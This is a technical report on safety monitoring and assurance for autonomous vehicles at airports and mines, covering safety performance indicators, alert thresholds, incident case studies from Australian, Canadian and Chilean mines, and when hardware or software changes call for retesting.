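The number of interventions depends on how often the vehicles need one and how often the operators notice. Suppose a fleet needs five safety-relevant interventions per 1,000 km all year. In spring, the operators make four and miss one. By autumn they are bored, and they make two and miss three. The monthly report shows that interventions have halved, although missed hazards have tripled.

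Research on truck drivers gives this some indirect support. Knipling's *Naturalistic Driving Events* reviews studies that used instruments to record hard braking, swerves and similar events. In one study of 3,270 events, the risk of an event was 1.9 times as high when observers rated the drivers as less fatigued. In another, events were rarest before dawn, when crashes caused by fatigue are most common. These drivers were at the wheel and not in a control room, but a driver has to be awake to swerve, and an operator likewise has to notice a hazard before intervening.

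A falling count can also mean that the software has improved. To find out, a site needs to know how often an intervention was necessary, whether or not anybody made one. It can log each time a person or object comes within the set safety distance of a moving vehicle, and check whether the operator acted. It can also stage unannounced alerts. If operators normally handle 19 out of 20 correctly but handle only 14 one month, the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance.

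### From a claim to an action

A metric can be used to test the safety case only after somebody has decided which claim it tests and what value would show that the claim is false. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, calls such a measure a safety performance indicator (SPI). According to the blog post *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021), an SPI needs a metric, measured evidence for its value, a threshold, and a claim in the safety case that depends on comparing that value with the threshold. A metric that lacks a threshold or a claim is only a key performance indicator (KPI). The post's example of a KPI is how smoothly a vehicle takes corners, which passengers care about but which may have nothing to do with crashes.

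A complete SPI for the warehouse truck could look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | From 2 m/s on a dry, level floor, the truck stops within its 3.0 m detection zone |
| Metric | Average deceleration over five full-brake stops |
| Evidence | A technician makes the stops each morning on the same dry, level patch and records the results |
| Early warning | Below 0.95 m/s², which gives a stopping distance of 2.9 m |
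| Threshold | Below 0.91 m/s², which gives 3.0 m |
| Action after a warning | The workshop replaces the brake pads within a week |
| Action below the threshold | The shift supervisor takes the truck out of service and tests the others, and a safety engineer reviews the claim |

The threshold comes from the stopping-distance formula with the same 0.4 s delay as before:

3.0 = 2 × 0.4 + 2²/(2a), so a = 0.91 m/s²

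At the rate of wear in the earlier example, from 1.0 to 0.8 m/s² in 60 days, the truck would take about 12 days to go from the warning to the threshold, so allowing a week for the repair leaves about five days to spare.

Even if new pads fix the truck, the safety engineer still has to respond, because the safety case presumably assumed that the pads would last until their next service, and they didn't. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger et al., 2024) describes three kinds of response to a violation: revising the safety case and its indicators, changing how the fleet operates, and changing the vehicle. Operational changes range from a lower speed or a new geofence to grounding the whole fleet. Here, a shorter service interval might be enough.

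A satisfied SPI proves less than a violated one because, as Ratiu and colleagues point out, a claim can be false while its indicator stays within the threshold. The truck could pass its morning test and then drive into a puddle in aisle 4, so the assumption of a dry floor needs its own indicator, such as the number of leaks staff find each week. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) adds that a quantitative method can explicitly model how a long good record affects confidence. Without such a method, the record can count only indirectly, through periodic expert reviews.

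Some violations of the safety case are visible only in data from the whole fleet, which a monitor on a single tractor doesn't have. If the safety case allows one scrape per 20,000 km, a scrape in the first week doesn't violate it. Staff have to compare the fleet's total scrapes with its total distance.

The truck's deceleration is a leading indicator, because it can reveal a problem before anyone gets hurt. A collision rate is a lagging indicator, which reflects what has already happened. UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators alone. This is sensible for a fleet of a few dozen vehicles, which may go months between collisions.

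Leading indicators can have gaps too. Ratiu and colleagues propose "meta-SPIs" that monitor the indicators. One detects losses that occurred when no lower-level indicator was in violation. If a truck hits a picker while every indicator is within its limits, the site is measuring the wrong things or its limits are too loose.

The indicators can also be used to update the risk estimate. In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, Denney and Pai (2024) derive safety indicators from the safety case for an autonomous aircraft taxiing system and use the measurements to revise its risk assessment. Chen and colleagues observe that safety cases have often been a final step in development, which works poorly for a system that changes quickly. An indicator with an owner and a threshold gives people a reason to revisit the safety case.

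### Metrics for remote operation

Brake tests reveal nothing about the control room. Forrest, Head and colleagues (2022), in *In-use safety monitoring requirements for remote operation*, a report from the British transport research company TRL, work backwards from hazardous events to metrics for remote operation. They sort causes into three levels:

| Level | Meaning | Example | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|
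| 1 | The hazardous event itself | A vehicle is stranded in a lane | Time from its request for help to the operator's action |
| 2 | The general reason | Information does not get through | Comes from the level 3 metrics |
| 3 | The specific fault | A slow or weak link | Latency, connection strength, bandwidth |

Running a red light is equally dangerous whether the operator was tired, the link dropped or the software missed the signal, so level 1 metrics allow a comparison between crewed and driverless vehicles. Metrics at the other two levels help staff find out why something happened and can reveal a weakness before any hazardous event occurs. Level 2 causes also include operator inattention, poor visibility and problems in handing over control.

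Forrest and colleagues want latency recorded as a value, a range and a standard deviation. This is a good idea, because an average of 200 ms can include occasional 2 s delays, in which a tractor at 15 km/h covers 8.3 m. The site can record waiting times the same way, since an average of 20 seconds doesn't show that one tractor waited ten minutes and held up the aircraft behind it.

One hazard that Forrest and colleagues list is that the operator does not intervene when required. The metrics for it include time to collision, breaches of the safety distance, and the number, speed and frequency of interventions. These can show that an operator failed to act, but Forrest and colleagues say that establishing whether the operator trusted the vehicle too much requires an investigation afterwards.

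The report also treats the operator as having an operational design domain. An operator who can safely supervise one tractor in daylight may be outside that domain with four tractors in fog, even if each tractor is within its own domain. A site could count the minutes each month in which an operator supervised more vehicles, or had worse video, than in any test the operator has passed.

The report's main example is a single car moving slowly on a controlled test site, with an operator constantly watching it in direct view. This is quite different from a control room monitoring 24 tractors. Acceptable waiting times had still not been determined in 2022. The metrics come from hazard analysis, so the report provides no evidence about which of them predict collisions. According to the report, each site needs its own priorities because the risks differ. A dropped link is more likely in a mine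 than in a modern warehouse, and a stranded vehicle with passengers on a busy road is more dangerous than a stranded machine in a warehouse.

A metric is useless if the vehicle doesn't transmit the data for it. Schubert and colleagues found in a German research project that people often did not know what information others needed to provide an indicator. Their process names a person or group to coordinate the work. Safety engineers work down from the safety requirements to the indicators they want, while experts on each function work up from the ways it can fail. System engineers know which components are connected, and the coordinator documents what each interface must deliver.

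At an airport, such a group could discover that a tractor's recorder leaves out brake commands while they are still easy to add. However, the process is based on experience from one project, and Schubert and colleagues do not show that it leads to better indicators.

### What Singapore's airports submit

CAAS wants each airport to use the monthly data from vehicle operators to detect precursor events, and to set leading and lagging indicators, alerts and targets for every autonomous vehicle. The airport should also have a process for suspending vehicles that exceed its infraction limits.

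The 2023 circular on indicators applies to the whole airport and recommends tracking accidents and serious incidents, frequent but minor events, and process measures such as training. Its minimum list includes vehicle occurrences and vehicles that fail to give way to aircraft. The airport sends CAAS its charts every month and reviews the indicators, alerts and targets at least once a year.

Neither circular specifies the indicators for autonomous vehicles, so an airport has to choose them with its vehicle operators. Recorded data has to be kept for only 30 days, so if the airport notices something odd in a monthly submission and asks for the recording from the first week, the operator may already have deleted it. A 90-day minimum would avoid this.

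### Working out an alert level

The circular suggests basing alert levels on the standard deviation of past data. Examples from Tanzania's aviation regulator, TCAA (2025), set them at the average plus one, two or three standard deviations. A lower level produces more false alerts but misses fewer real changes.

Suppose operators have averaged 4 interventions per 1,000 km. In a month with 1,500 km, the expected number is 6. If interventions are independent, the count follows the same Poisson distribution as the zero-event bound, with a standard deviation of √6, or about 2.4. The probability of 12 or more is

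P(12 or more) = 1 − Σ e^(−6) × 6^k / k!, summed over k from 0 to 11, ≈ 0.02

A site with 20 such indicators would average 0.4 false signals a month (20 × 0.02), or about one every two and a half months. The next table compares this rate with those at other alert levels.

| Alert at | Chance in a normal month | Chance in a month when the true rate has doubled | False signals from 20 indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
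| 9 or more (above average + 1 standard deviation) | 15% | 84% | Three a month |
| 11 or more (above average + 2) | 4% | 65% | One every five weeks |
| 12 or more | 2% | 54% | One every two and a half months |
| 14 or more (above average + 3) | 0.4% | 32% | One every 14 months |

If the rate doubles, an alert set at 12 has about a 90% chance of going off within three months, which seems a reasonable compromise for interventions. When it goes off, somebody should review each of the 12 events, because they may share a cause, such as a new advertising banner that the lidar mistakes for a wall. A failure to give way to an aircraft, however, deserves an investigation the first time it happens, whatever the monthly average.

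Setting alert levels for each vehicle produces far more false signals than setting them for the fleet. An airport with 24 tractors and 20 indicators for each has 480 charts. If each chart has a 2% chance of a false signal in a month, the airport can expect about ten a month. It can set most of its alerts for the fleet and keep the charts for individual tractors to help with diagnosis.

The alert level also has to be adjusted for the distance driven. In a month with 3,000 km, the baseline predicts 12 interventions. An airport that recalculates the baseline every year may miss a slow deterioration. If the intervention rate rises by a fifth each year, it doubles in four years, but with yearly recalculation the monthly chance of an alert stays at around 6%. The chart should therefore also show the rate from commissioning.

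A fleet can also meet a target by chance. TCAA gives the example of a 5% improvement between yearly averages. For a site with 6 interventions a month, or 72 a year, that is a drop of fewer than four interventions. A fleet that hasn't changed would meet that target more than a third of the time.

### Do precursors predict serious harm?

The case for counting minor events goes back to Heinrich, who concluded in the 1930s that many minor incidents and near misses precede each severe one. Safety managers often draw this as a triangle, with deaths at the top. If serious and minor events have the same causes, a site can prevent deaths by fixing what causes near misses.

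Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, tested the idea with data from more than 25,000 sites. According to *The safety triangle*, ISHN's summary of the results, the triangle appeared when the researchers defined severity by days lost from work, but not when they used the American mining regulator's severity categories.

In *Lagging or leading?*, Yorio, Haas and colleagues (2020) followed 24,910 American mines from 2006 to 2017 to see whether minor events come before deaths. Each additional near miss in one year was associated with 3% higher odds of a fatal event at the same mine in the next, and ten more with about 34% higher odds. Injuries that cost working days and minor reportable injuries also predicted fatal events. Permanently disabling injuries did not, perhaps because there were too few of them.

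This evidence is useful but doesn't transfer easily to a driverless fleet. The near misses were events that mines must report by law, such as roof falls and fires, not trucks that braked late. The study adjusted for hours worked but not for the type of mine. An underground coal mine may have both more roof falls and more deaths than a gravel pit, which could account for part of the link between near misses and deaths.

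Mines reported 67% more near misses in the year after a fatal event. People probably reported more because a colleague had died, although the mines may also have become more dangerous. A manager who treats every rise in near-miss reports as bad news will discourage people from reporting them. Haas, Demich and McGuire (2020), in *Learning from Workers' Near-miss Reports to Improve Organizational Management*, note that most companies require near-miss reports, although the value of these reports is unclear.

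Automatic counts don't depend on anyone's willingness to report. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) compared hard braking with police-reported crashes on individual stretches of road in California and Virginia. Hard braking appeared on 18 times as many stretches as crashes did, and in both states, stretches with more hard braking had higher crash rates. One motorway merge in California had more than 80 crashes in ten years, and its rate of hard braking was over 70 times the average for the state's motorways.

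The link between hard braking and crashes was much stronger in Virginia, where the coefficient was 0.23, than in California, where it was 0.02. If the model uses natural logarithms, a doubling of hard braking went with a crash rate 17% higher in Virginia and 1.4% higher in California. The braking data came from a recent month and the crashes from several earlier years, so the study can identify dangerous places but can't show that a rise in braking this month predicts a crash next month. For an airport, a map of where its tractors brake hard is probably more useful than the monthly total.

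Researchers call such stand-ins for crashes surrogate safety measures, and they disagree about how far to trust them. Knipling objects that minor events and serious crashes have different causes. In a study of 100 cars fitted with recording instruments, the distribution of weather conditions was almost the same for crashes and near-crashes, with a correlation of 0.99. The correlation was only 0.18 for the factors that triggered the events, such as an object in the road. Drivers reacted in 95% of near-crashes but only 66% of crashes.

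The figure of 0.18 is less damaging than it looks, because the study spread only 69 crashes over 54 factors, so chance alone would weaken the match. The difference in reactions is harder to dismiss. *Enhancing Traffic Safety Analysis with Digital Twin Technology* (2025) also notes that crashes often happen without any evasive action, and that some evasive actions involve no danger. Knipling accepts narrower uses, such as treating hard braking as a proxy for forward collisions in traffic.

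Measures based on distance and speed do not require a reaction, but their thresholds are uncertain. One example is time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) reports that researchers agree that very low values signal danger, but have not agreed about higher ones. It also reports that surrogate measures are reliable for ranking severity but not for estimating absolute risk.

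Braking margin can distinguish a vehicle that will stop in time from one that won't, even when their times to collision are equal. For example, a baggage tractor travelling at 15 km/h towards a worker 6 m ahead and one travelling at 5 km/h towards a worker 2 m ahead both have a time to collision of 1.4 s. With the half-second delay and the deceleration of 2 m/s² assumed earlier, the slower tractor stops in 1.2 m, but the faster one needs 6.4 m and hits the worker.

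Driverless vehicles make Knipling's objection more serious. A tractor that fails to detect a kneeling mechanic does not brake, so the trip on which it hits him may add nothing to the hard-braking count. To catch such failures, a site needs data that doesn't rely on the tractor's own detection. It could mount cameras at a few busy junctions and measure how often a tractor passes within a metre of a person without slowing, as a share of all the times it passes someone.

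UL 4600 strongly recommends comparing the leading indicators' predictions with later lagging results and recalibrating accordingly. A small site can hardly do this alone. With one collision every 20,000 km and 1,500 km of driving a month, it would have a collision about every 13 months. Forrest and colleagues recommend that organisations share their data through a central body that removes identifying details, as American aviation does. They also warn that this can remove useful information. For example, a collision's location may identify the airport but also explain why the collision happened.

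## What have incidents at controlled sites shown?

Mining has the longest public record of incidents with driverless vehicles, and much of it comes from Australia, which had 706 of the world's 1,070 autonomous haul trucks in 2022. *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective* (Haight and Burgess-Limerick, 2023), a report funded by the American workplace safety institute NIOSH, identified 53 incidents involving autonomous haul trucks among those that Western Australian mines reported to the regulator between January 2010 and May 2021. In 18 of the 53, a crewed vehicle entered road that the control system had reserved for a truck, and seven of these 18 incidents ended in a collision. In ten others, a truck lost traction on a wet road. Broken mechanical or electrical parts caused another ten.

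### A junction that was only on the map

The collision at the unmarked junction mentioned earlier, one of the seven, happened in August 2014 at BHP's Jimblebar mine and is the subject of Incident Report 226. During a night shift, a control room operator told a driverless truck to turn right at the junction and drive round a loop to line up under an excavator. The junction and the loop were live in the control system, but the junction had no signs or markings. The driver of a water cart coming the other way did not know the truck was about to turn, and took evasive action too late. The collision caused the driver minor injuries and badly damaged the truck.

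The truck detected the cart but was travelling at about 40 km/h. A vehicle needs 36 m to stop from that speed, given the half-second delay and 2 m/s² deceleration assumed earlier for a baggage tractor. A haul truck on a dirt road may need more.

According to WorkSafe WA, the map did not match the ground, the mine's procedures for changing roads in the control system were inadequate, and the driver expected an ordinary stretch of road. It lists no broken component among the causes. The cart had a screen for following the truck, but the driver was not fully aware of the truck's planned path.

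Tests of the truck itself would not have revealed the problem. A check of each new road could have, if someone had to visit the junction and compare it with the map before a controller could use the road. If the cart was transmitting its position, the control system could also have used that telemetry to warn that the two paths were about to cross.

Haight and Burgess-Limerick quote the regulator's summaries of several similar events. The last two columns below are an assessment based on those short descriptions.

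| Incident | Where the cause lay | What could have revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| March 2016: a water cart driver saw a truck on the screen, judged that there was room and drove on. The truck's wheels locked as it braked, and they collided | Human expectation, and the truck's poor view of the cart | Staged approaches from every side |
| January 2018: a light vehicle crossed less than 10 m in front of a turning truck and did not stop | Human expectation | A replay of the truck's data, which is how the event came to light |
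| May 2018: a drill rig drove through a line of cones into a crewed area because its digital boundary was wrong | Map | A comparison of the boundary with the cones before release |
| October 2018: a worker restarted a stopped truck and drove it into the path of another before it was transmitting its position | Vehicle and procedure | Timing the start-up during commissioning |
| June 2019: a light tower shone into a water cart's windscreen, and the driver misread the truck's location on the screen | Road and human expectation | A night drive through each junction |

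In another case, a driver strayed into a truck's lane while looking at a screen mounted between the front seats. The screen is supposed to prevent collisions, so the site should test it with ordinary drivers, at night and at real junctions, before relying on it.

The light vehicle that crossed in front of the truck is the most worrying case in the table. The light vehicle's driver did not report the incident, and Haight and Burgess-Limerick suspect the driver trusted the truck to stop. People may take such chances more often as the trucks get better at stopping. A site can look for such behaviour by replaying a sample of each week's hard stops, including unreported ones.

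Some trucks have also moved unexpectedly when a lost data link returned. At the Goonyella coal mine in Queensland, an excavator operator left the cab during a communications failure. The link came back while the operator was returning, and a driverless truck reversed into the excavator, according to Mining Monthly. Nobody was hurt. In February 2019, a truck at Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine stopped when its Wi-Fi failed. After the link returned, the truck's lidar detected a parked truck behind it and it stayed still, but then it reversed into the parked truck.

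Haight and Burgess-Limerick disagree with Fortescue's chief executive, who said this was not a failure of the autonomous system. They have the better argument, because a truck that detects an obstacle and then reverses into it has failed in some way. The two trucks that drove off during a recovery, described earlier, also started moving when a hold disappeared. Tests of what the vehicle does when the link returns should therefore include a dummy obstacle behind it.

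### The excavator that the dozers could not locate

On 27 May 2019, a semi-autonomous dozer at the Wilpinjong coal mine in New South Wales reversed into a 120-tonne excavator with its operator inside. A person in a control trailer steers the dozer's first push in each lane, or slot, and the dozer then repeats it up to 12 times without help.

The NSW Resources Regulator's *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* (2019) describes several safeguards that had failed or were missing by that afternoon:

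- An earth bank was supposed to separate the excavator from the dozers, but there was a gap in it behind slot 16, where the dozer was working. Supervisors had not noticed.
- The excavator's position system was out of order because of a damaged sensor, and the machine had no connection to the dozers' own system. Neither the dozers nor the control trailer could tell where it was.
- After the lunch break, the excavator operator discussed the afternoon's work with the people controlling the dozers, but they did not go through where each dozer was. The operator believed that all three had moved to the southern end.
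- Staff had not reset the cameras that gave an overview of the area, and the picture shared a screen with another system.

The dozer operator was busy with a fault on another machine. The dozer pushed the excavator about 1.5 m sideways into the base of the rock face, then hit it several more times while driving toward its programmed position. It stopped about 14 seconds after first contact, when its software detected that the tracks had been slipping for five seconds. The excavator operator was unhurt but needed help to get out because the collision had damaged the ladder.

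The site's two geofences did not help, because the excavator had been inside both all shift.

The causes were mostly procedure and human expectation, but the design made the mistakes dangerous because the dozer could not detect an untracked machine. Parking an empty, untracked vehicle in a slot during commissioning would probably have shown this. The missing position signal that day was also a warning. Health monitoring at a shared site has to include the crewed machines, and a dozer should not start a push unless the system can locate every machine meant to be nearby.

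The mine had considered collision avoidance for crewed machines in its risk assessment and decided it was not reasonably practicable. Its fleet grew from one semi-autonomous dozer in 2015 to four by 2018, but the assessment did not cover whether the larger fleet needed additional controls. After the collision, the mine fitted the excavator with a system that sounds an alert when a dozer comes within 25 m and stops the dozer at 20 m. Everyone who enters the area now carries a device that can stop all dozers within 400 m.

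The mine's owner, Peabody, said it had added the new measures to its procedures before the regulator published its report in October, according to International Coal News' *Wilpinjong introduces measures after semi-autonomous equipment collision*. If the mine could do this within about four months, the earlier judgement that collision avoidance was impracticable looks weak.

The investigators were unusually open about the mine's decisions. Their team included representatives of the mine, its workers and the regulator, and it aimed to find causes rather than gather evidence for a prosecution. Other regulators could usefully copy this arrangement for driverless vehicles, because the company holds most of the data.

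### Trucks that slide and spin

A truck that detects a vehicle in time still needs enough grip to stop. British Columbia publishes weekly lists of incidents at its mines, and many of the entries for autonomous trucks involve a loss of grip. The Government of British Columbia's *Weekly Summary of Reportable Incidents* (2025) for the week from 27 October describes an empty autonomous truck that spun about 100 degrees at 45 km/h and stopped in the oncoming lane. Another spun about 110 degrees at only 21 km/h.

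Nineteen of the weekly summaries from September 2025 to June 2026 contain 41 entries about autonomous trucks or the zones they work in:

| Type of entry | Number |
|---|---|
| Slide, spin or lane departure | 30 |
| Fire | 6 |
| Person or vehicle without the required protection | 4 |
| Near miss with a light vehicle | 1 |

None of the 41 incident records mentions an injury. Of the 30 slides and lane departures, 18 took a truck into the oncoming lane, and at least 16 involved a spin. Fourteen happened in the four weeks from 8 December. For the worst of those weeks, the Government of British Columbia listed five trucks that slid into the oncoming lane, one of them for about 123 m.

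Some slides came close to people. In June 2026, a truck descending a ramp slid beside a grader, spun 180 degrees and hit a berm, a bank of earth along the road. In the same week, a light vehicle entered the path of a loaded truck at an intersection, and the truck stopped about 3 m away. Human control did not always help. In November 2025, a person took over a truck that had already slid and tried to move it, but it slid backwards more than 80 m.

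The entries give enough detail for a rough estimate of grip. One truck slid about 94 m from 33 km/h. If that was its speed when the slide began, its average deceleration was

a = v²/2d = 9.2²/(2 × 94) ≈ 0.45 m/s²

This is less than a quarter of the deceleration assumed for the baggage tractor. Slope may account for part of the difference, but a stopping distance calculated for a dry road would be far too short either way. Two trucks slid at 16 and 17 km/h, close to the top speed of a baggage tractor. Tractors are far lighter and run on paved surfaces, but an airport with icy winters should still take the risk of sliding seriously.

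These reports cannot be used to calculate an incident rate because they do not state the distance driven, the hours worked or the number of trucks. The same 19 summaries also describe about 30 slides by haul trucks that they do not label as autonomous, including one of about 400 m. The similar counts do not show that the two kinds of truck are equally likely to slide, because the distances are unknown. If the other trucks drove four times as far as the autonomous ones, the autonomous trucks slid about four times as often per kilometre, and if they drove a quarter as far, about a quarter as often. The labels are also not fully consistent. The count can't be scaled up to a year because 15 of the 19 summaries cover weeks between November and mid-March.

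The entries also contain little about causes, except for a few mentions of snow and wet roads. The Western Australian summaries are more informative. In July 2017, an empty truck lost traction at 47 km/h on a curved ramp that the mine had watered too heavily. It braked, drifted out of its lane, braked harder and slid into a bank. Engineers concluded that the truck had operated as designed. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* suggests that emergency braking may not have been the best response to a slide. In that case, both the design and the wet road would have contributed to the accident. In two other cases, an autonomous truck lost control after rain and hit another autonomous truck.

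A commissioning team can find this weakness by driving an empty truck down a watered ramp at gradually increasing speeds. In service, telemetry can detect it at the first wheel slip. The control system could then slow every truck approaching the same spot until someone has inspected the road. Several slides in one week suggest that a mine had earlier warnings it could have used, but the summaries do not name the mines, so the slides may have happened at different ones.

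### What one mine's own records contained

Todd Pascoe, a researcher at Curtin University in Western Australia, analysed a mine's internal records, which also cover incidents the mine did not have to report to the regulator. The work includes a doctoral thesis, *An Evaluation of Driverless Haul Truck Incidents on a Mine Site* (2020). Haight and Burgess-Limerick identify the mine as Jimblebar.

Pascoe extracted incidents from the mine's safety database for the financial years 2014 to 2018, when the mine was changing from crewed to driverless trucks. Pascoe then read 1,223 reports and classified them by whether a truck was involved, who or what was driving, what happened and which hazard caused it. This left 998 truck incidents.

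| | Crewed trucks | Driverless trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 566 | 432 |
| Incidents per million truck hours | 968 | 866 |
| Most common type | Driver injury (136) | Leaving the lane (190) |
| Most common hazard | Driver awareness (140) | Road conditions (116) |

The driverless rate is 11% lower. With counts of this size, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in 12 even if the true rates were equal. The kinds of incident changed much more than the rate did. Driverless trucks stopped at once when they lost the network, which often took them out of their lane. Early in the rollout, trucks braked abruptly from 60 km/h when they reached a 20 km/h zone. The trucks could not detect wet roads, so they depended on people to set lower speed limits, whereas the drivers of crewed trucks had slowed down by themselves and warned each other.

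Another 66 driverless incidents involved the machines that clean up around excavators. The control system can move a truck's lane from one side of an excavator to the other, and dozer drivers who were not watching their screens were surprised by trucks coming towards them. The map and the drivers' expectations both contributed. Telemetry could have revealed the problem, because the system has the data to detect when it is about to draw a lane through a space where a dozer is working.

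Injury rates are the strongest evidence of a benefit. Crewed trucks had about 233 driver injuries per million truck hours, many of them to backs, shoulders and necks. Pascoe lists three injuries for driverless trucks, or about six per million truck hours. One person hurt a shoulder lifting a fuel hose, another was injured when a truck braked suddenly during a test, and a third put a hand into a spinning lidar. The list seems to omit the water cart driver from Incident Report 226, who was hurt at the same mine in the same period. Even with that injury included, the rate was about 97% lower than for crewed trucks.

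Pascoe also found that a search limited to health and safety records missed many driverless incidents, because staff had filed them as financial ones. When nobody is in the cab, damage to a truck can seem like only a repair expense. Other sites could easily make the same mistake and report a safety improvement that comes partly from a change in filing.

The study covers one mine, and its categories depend on how Pascoe interpreted short descriptions. Its best-known result, a fall of more than 90% in the mine's truck incident rate, from 589 per million hours in 2014 to 51 in 2018, comes from inconsistent data. The average rate for the whole period is 921, but the highest for any single year is 858. Total incidents divided by total hours can't exceed the highest yearly rate, so at least some of the counts or hours must be wrong or calculated on a different basis. Most of the fall also came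 in the last year, when the rate dropped from 540 to 51. Haight and Burgess-Limerick repeat the 90% figure, as does *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining*, which they wrote with three colleagues. The figure should not be used as evidence until someone publishes the hours for each year.

### Who counted, and what did they count?

Most other evidence that autonomous haulage reduces harm comes from companies that operate or sell it.

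| Source of the figure | Claim | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| BHP | 75% fewer collision incidents at Jimblebar than at its non-autonomous mines | Counts, hours and differences between the mines |
| BHP | 65% fewer events with fatal potential across its Western Australian iron ore division from 2018 to 2022 | The share due to automation |
| Rio Tinto | 0.27 collision near misses per million truck hours at autonomous sites, against 2.76 at crewed sites | Counts, and a comparison within the same country |
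| Komatsu | No injuries related to autonomous haul trucks since 2008 | Hours, and whether it covers other makers' trucks |

AMSJ's *Mining giant accelerates automation after fewer accidents* reports that BHP sped up the automation of nearly its entire heavy vehicle fleet because of the 75% difference. The figure may be right, but it compares different mines, whose layout, age, traffic and management also affect collisions.

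Rio Tinto at least gives a rate per truck hour. About half of its surface sites use autonomous haulage, but most of those are in Australia, and Haight and Burgess-Limerick warn that Australian sites may differ from the others in ways unrelated to automation. The number of events is also probably small. At 0.27 near misses per million truck hours, 100 trucks each working 6,000 hours a year would have about one every six years.

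The definitions also vary. Jimblebar recorded 135 driverless incidents in which the system detected a possible collision with another machine, or about 270 per million truck hours, a thousand times Rio Tinto's near-miss rate. The trucks can hardly differ that much in safety, so the two companies must be counting different things.

The claim of no injuries in *AHS and Safety*, which the truck maker Komatsu placed in a trade magazine as partner content, is the easiest to check. It is false as worded, because the water cart driver was hurt in 2014, but it might be true of trucks that use Komatsu's own system.

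There is still evidence of safety benefits. In January 2018, lightning struck an empty autonomous truck in Western Australia, and the exploding tyre damaged the cab where a driver would have been sitting. The fall in driver injuries at Jimblebar is too large to explain by chance or reporting habits. Weaker evidence suggests that autonomy also reduces collisions. Better comparisons are becoming harder to make because more than 90% of Rio Tinto's trucks in the Pilbara region are now autonomous, according to the trade publication MINE, and few crewed trucks remain on the same ground.

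The figures provide much less evidence about people who still work near the trucks. The injury rate per truck hour falls when drivers leave their cabs, even if the risk to a grader driver stays the same or rises. To measure the risk to these workers, a mine would have to divide the number of injuries to road crews, technicians and light vehicle drivers by the hours they spend in the autonomous zone.

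This was part of the disagreement at BHP's Escondida copper mine in Chile in August 2025. The workers' union said that an autonomous truck collided with a shovel on 25 August and that another overturned the week before (Cambero, Siniawski and colleagues, *Escondida mine union warns of self-driving truck accidents*). The union reported no injuries but warned of a "huge risk" to workers. BHP replied that one of the incidents happened in March and that nobody was exposed in the collision with the shovel, which it was still investigating. It also said it had "totally eliminated" people's exposure when material is moved in the pit. The union's head, Patricio Tapia, pointed out that workers still do other jobs in the area, such as maintaining roads.

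Both sides had reasons to present the events their own way. BHP had announced the end of a five-year rollout the month before, and the union has often criticised the company and has gone on strike during contract negotiations. Neither account gives a cause, so it is unclear whether the vehicle, the road, the map or a procedure was at fault. BHP also did not say whether an operator in the shovel's cab would count as exposed. The trucks' logs should show the date of the rollover, and the position records of crewed vehicles and staff could show how close anyone was to either truck. If BHP gave those records to the regulator and the union, both sides could at least work from the same record of events.

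## When does a change require new tests or a halt to service?

Two of the collisions at Australian mines followed changes to the site or fleet: the unmarked junction at Jimblebar and the additional dozers at Wilpinjong. An approval should therefore describe one configuration at one site in enough detail for staff to notice when it no longer applies.

CAAS has a usable definition of a configuration, written for deciding whether a record from another airport counts. It covers the hardware, down to processors and mechanical parts, the driving software and its decision-making algorithms, and settings such as emergency protocols. CAAS also wants the airport to identify which changes to driving rules, layout or operating locations could undermine the earlier risk assessment. If the airport turns a one-way lane into a two-way one, the assessment for that lane is out of date even though the tractor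 hasn't changed.

### Four changes and the evidence they leave

| Change | Evidence that survives | What to repeat | Singapore's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement lidar of the same model | Nearly all of it | Calibration and a short detection check | Allowed even during closed-area tests |
| New lidar model | Braking, steering, route and radio surveys | Detection tests, rain tests, fault alarms | Closed-area phase may have to be repeated |
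| Perception software update | Braking, sensor mounting, surveys | Detection tests, then a gradual release | The same, unless the update is routine |
| New route or hours | Tests in conditions that stay the same | Surveys and junction tests, or night driving | New test items for a route, relevant trial phases for new hours |

A technician who replaces a broken lidar with an identical one has to make sure the new one points the same way. If it tilts up by one degree, its beams are 26 cm too high at 15 m, and the lowest ones may pass over a person lying on the road. Recalibration therefore makes sense after every replacement as well as during periodic maintenance. The technician can then put a low box 15 m ahead of the tractor and confirm that the tractor detects it. The record should include the lidar's firmware version, because a manufacturer can change the firmware without changing the model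 name.

If a lidar is replaced with a different model, the old detection results no longer apply. CAAS says the closed-area phase "might have to be conducted again" after a change of sensor type or the addition or removal of a sensor, but the live phases need not be. Even if the repeated closed-area phase is incident-free, its 1,000 km give an upper bound on the incident rate about 27 times as high as the one from phase 2. The old kilometres remain relevant because the brakes and the route are the same, but they provide little evidence about what the new lidar detects.

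The closed-area phase also has no rain requirement, so a tractor could return to work in heavy rain with a new lidar that nobody has tested in those conditions. Until the lidar has passed the rain tests, the airport can put a safety driver back on board in wet weather, as it would for a tractor that has not finished its rain trial.

**Perception update.** The same rule applies to software that changes how the vehicle analyses sensor data, if the change affects safety-critical functions or performance. Regular updates and security patches are exempt if they don't change the core functionality. The developer knows best which kind of update it has written, but it also has a reason to classify the update as routine. For example, an update described as "better handling of puddles" may use a retrained model that detects the same classes of object but fails to detect some people the old model would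 have detected.

Comparing the old and new versions of a system is more reliable than relying on a description of the update. Engineers can run both versions on the same recorded scenes and list every person, vehicle or object that only one of them detected. If the list is empty, the update is probably routine.

The rule has a gap for planning software, which decides when to pull out of a junction or how long to wait for a worker to cross. This software does not analyse sensor data in the usual sense, so the rule may not require repeat tests for a new version. It should, because planning software can cause a collision even when detection is perfect.

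On a new route, the tractor's braking and detection results still apply if the surface, slopes and traffic are similar, but staff have to survey the road, radio coverage and junctions. If a change of hours means repeating all five trial phases, the minimum night driving totals 12,300 km or 616 moving hours. That would take ten tractors a month at 40 km each per night.

An unchanged tractor that starts working at night may therefore need 12 times as much driving as one with a new lidar model. This seems backwards, because although darkness greatly affects a camera, a lidar supplies its own light, so some of the daytime evidence still applies at night.

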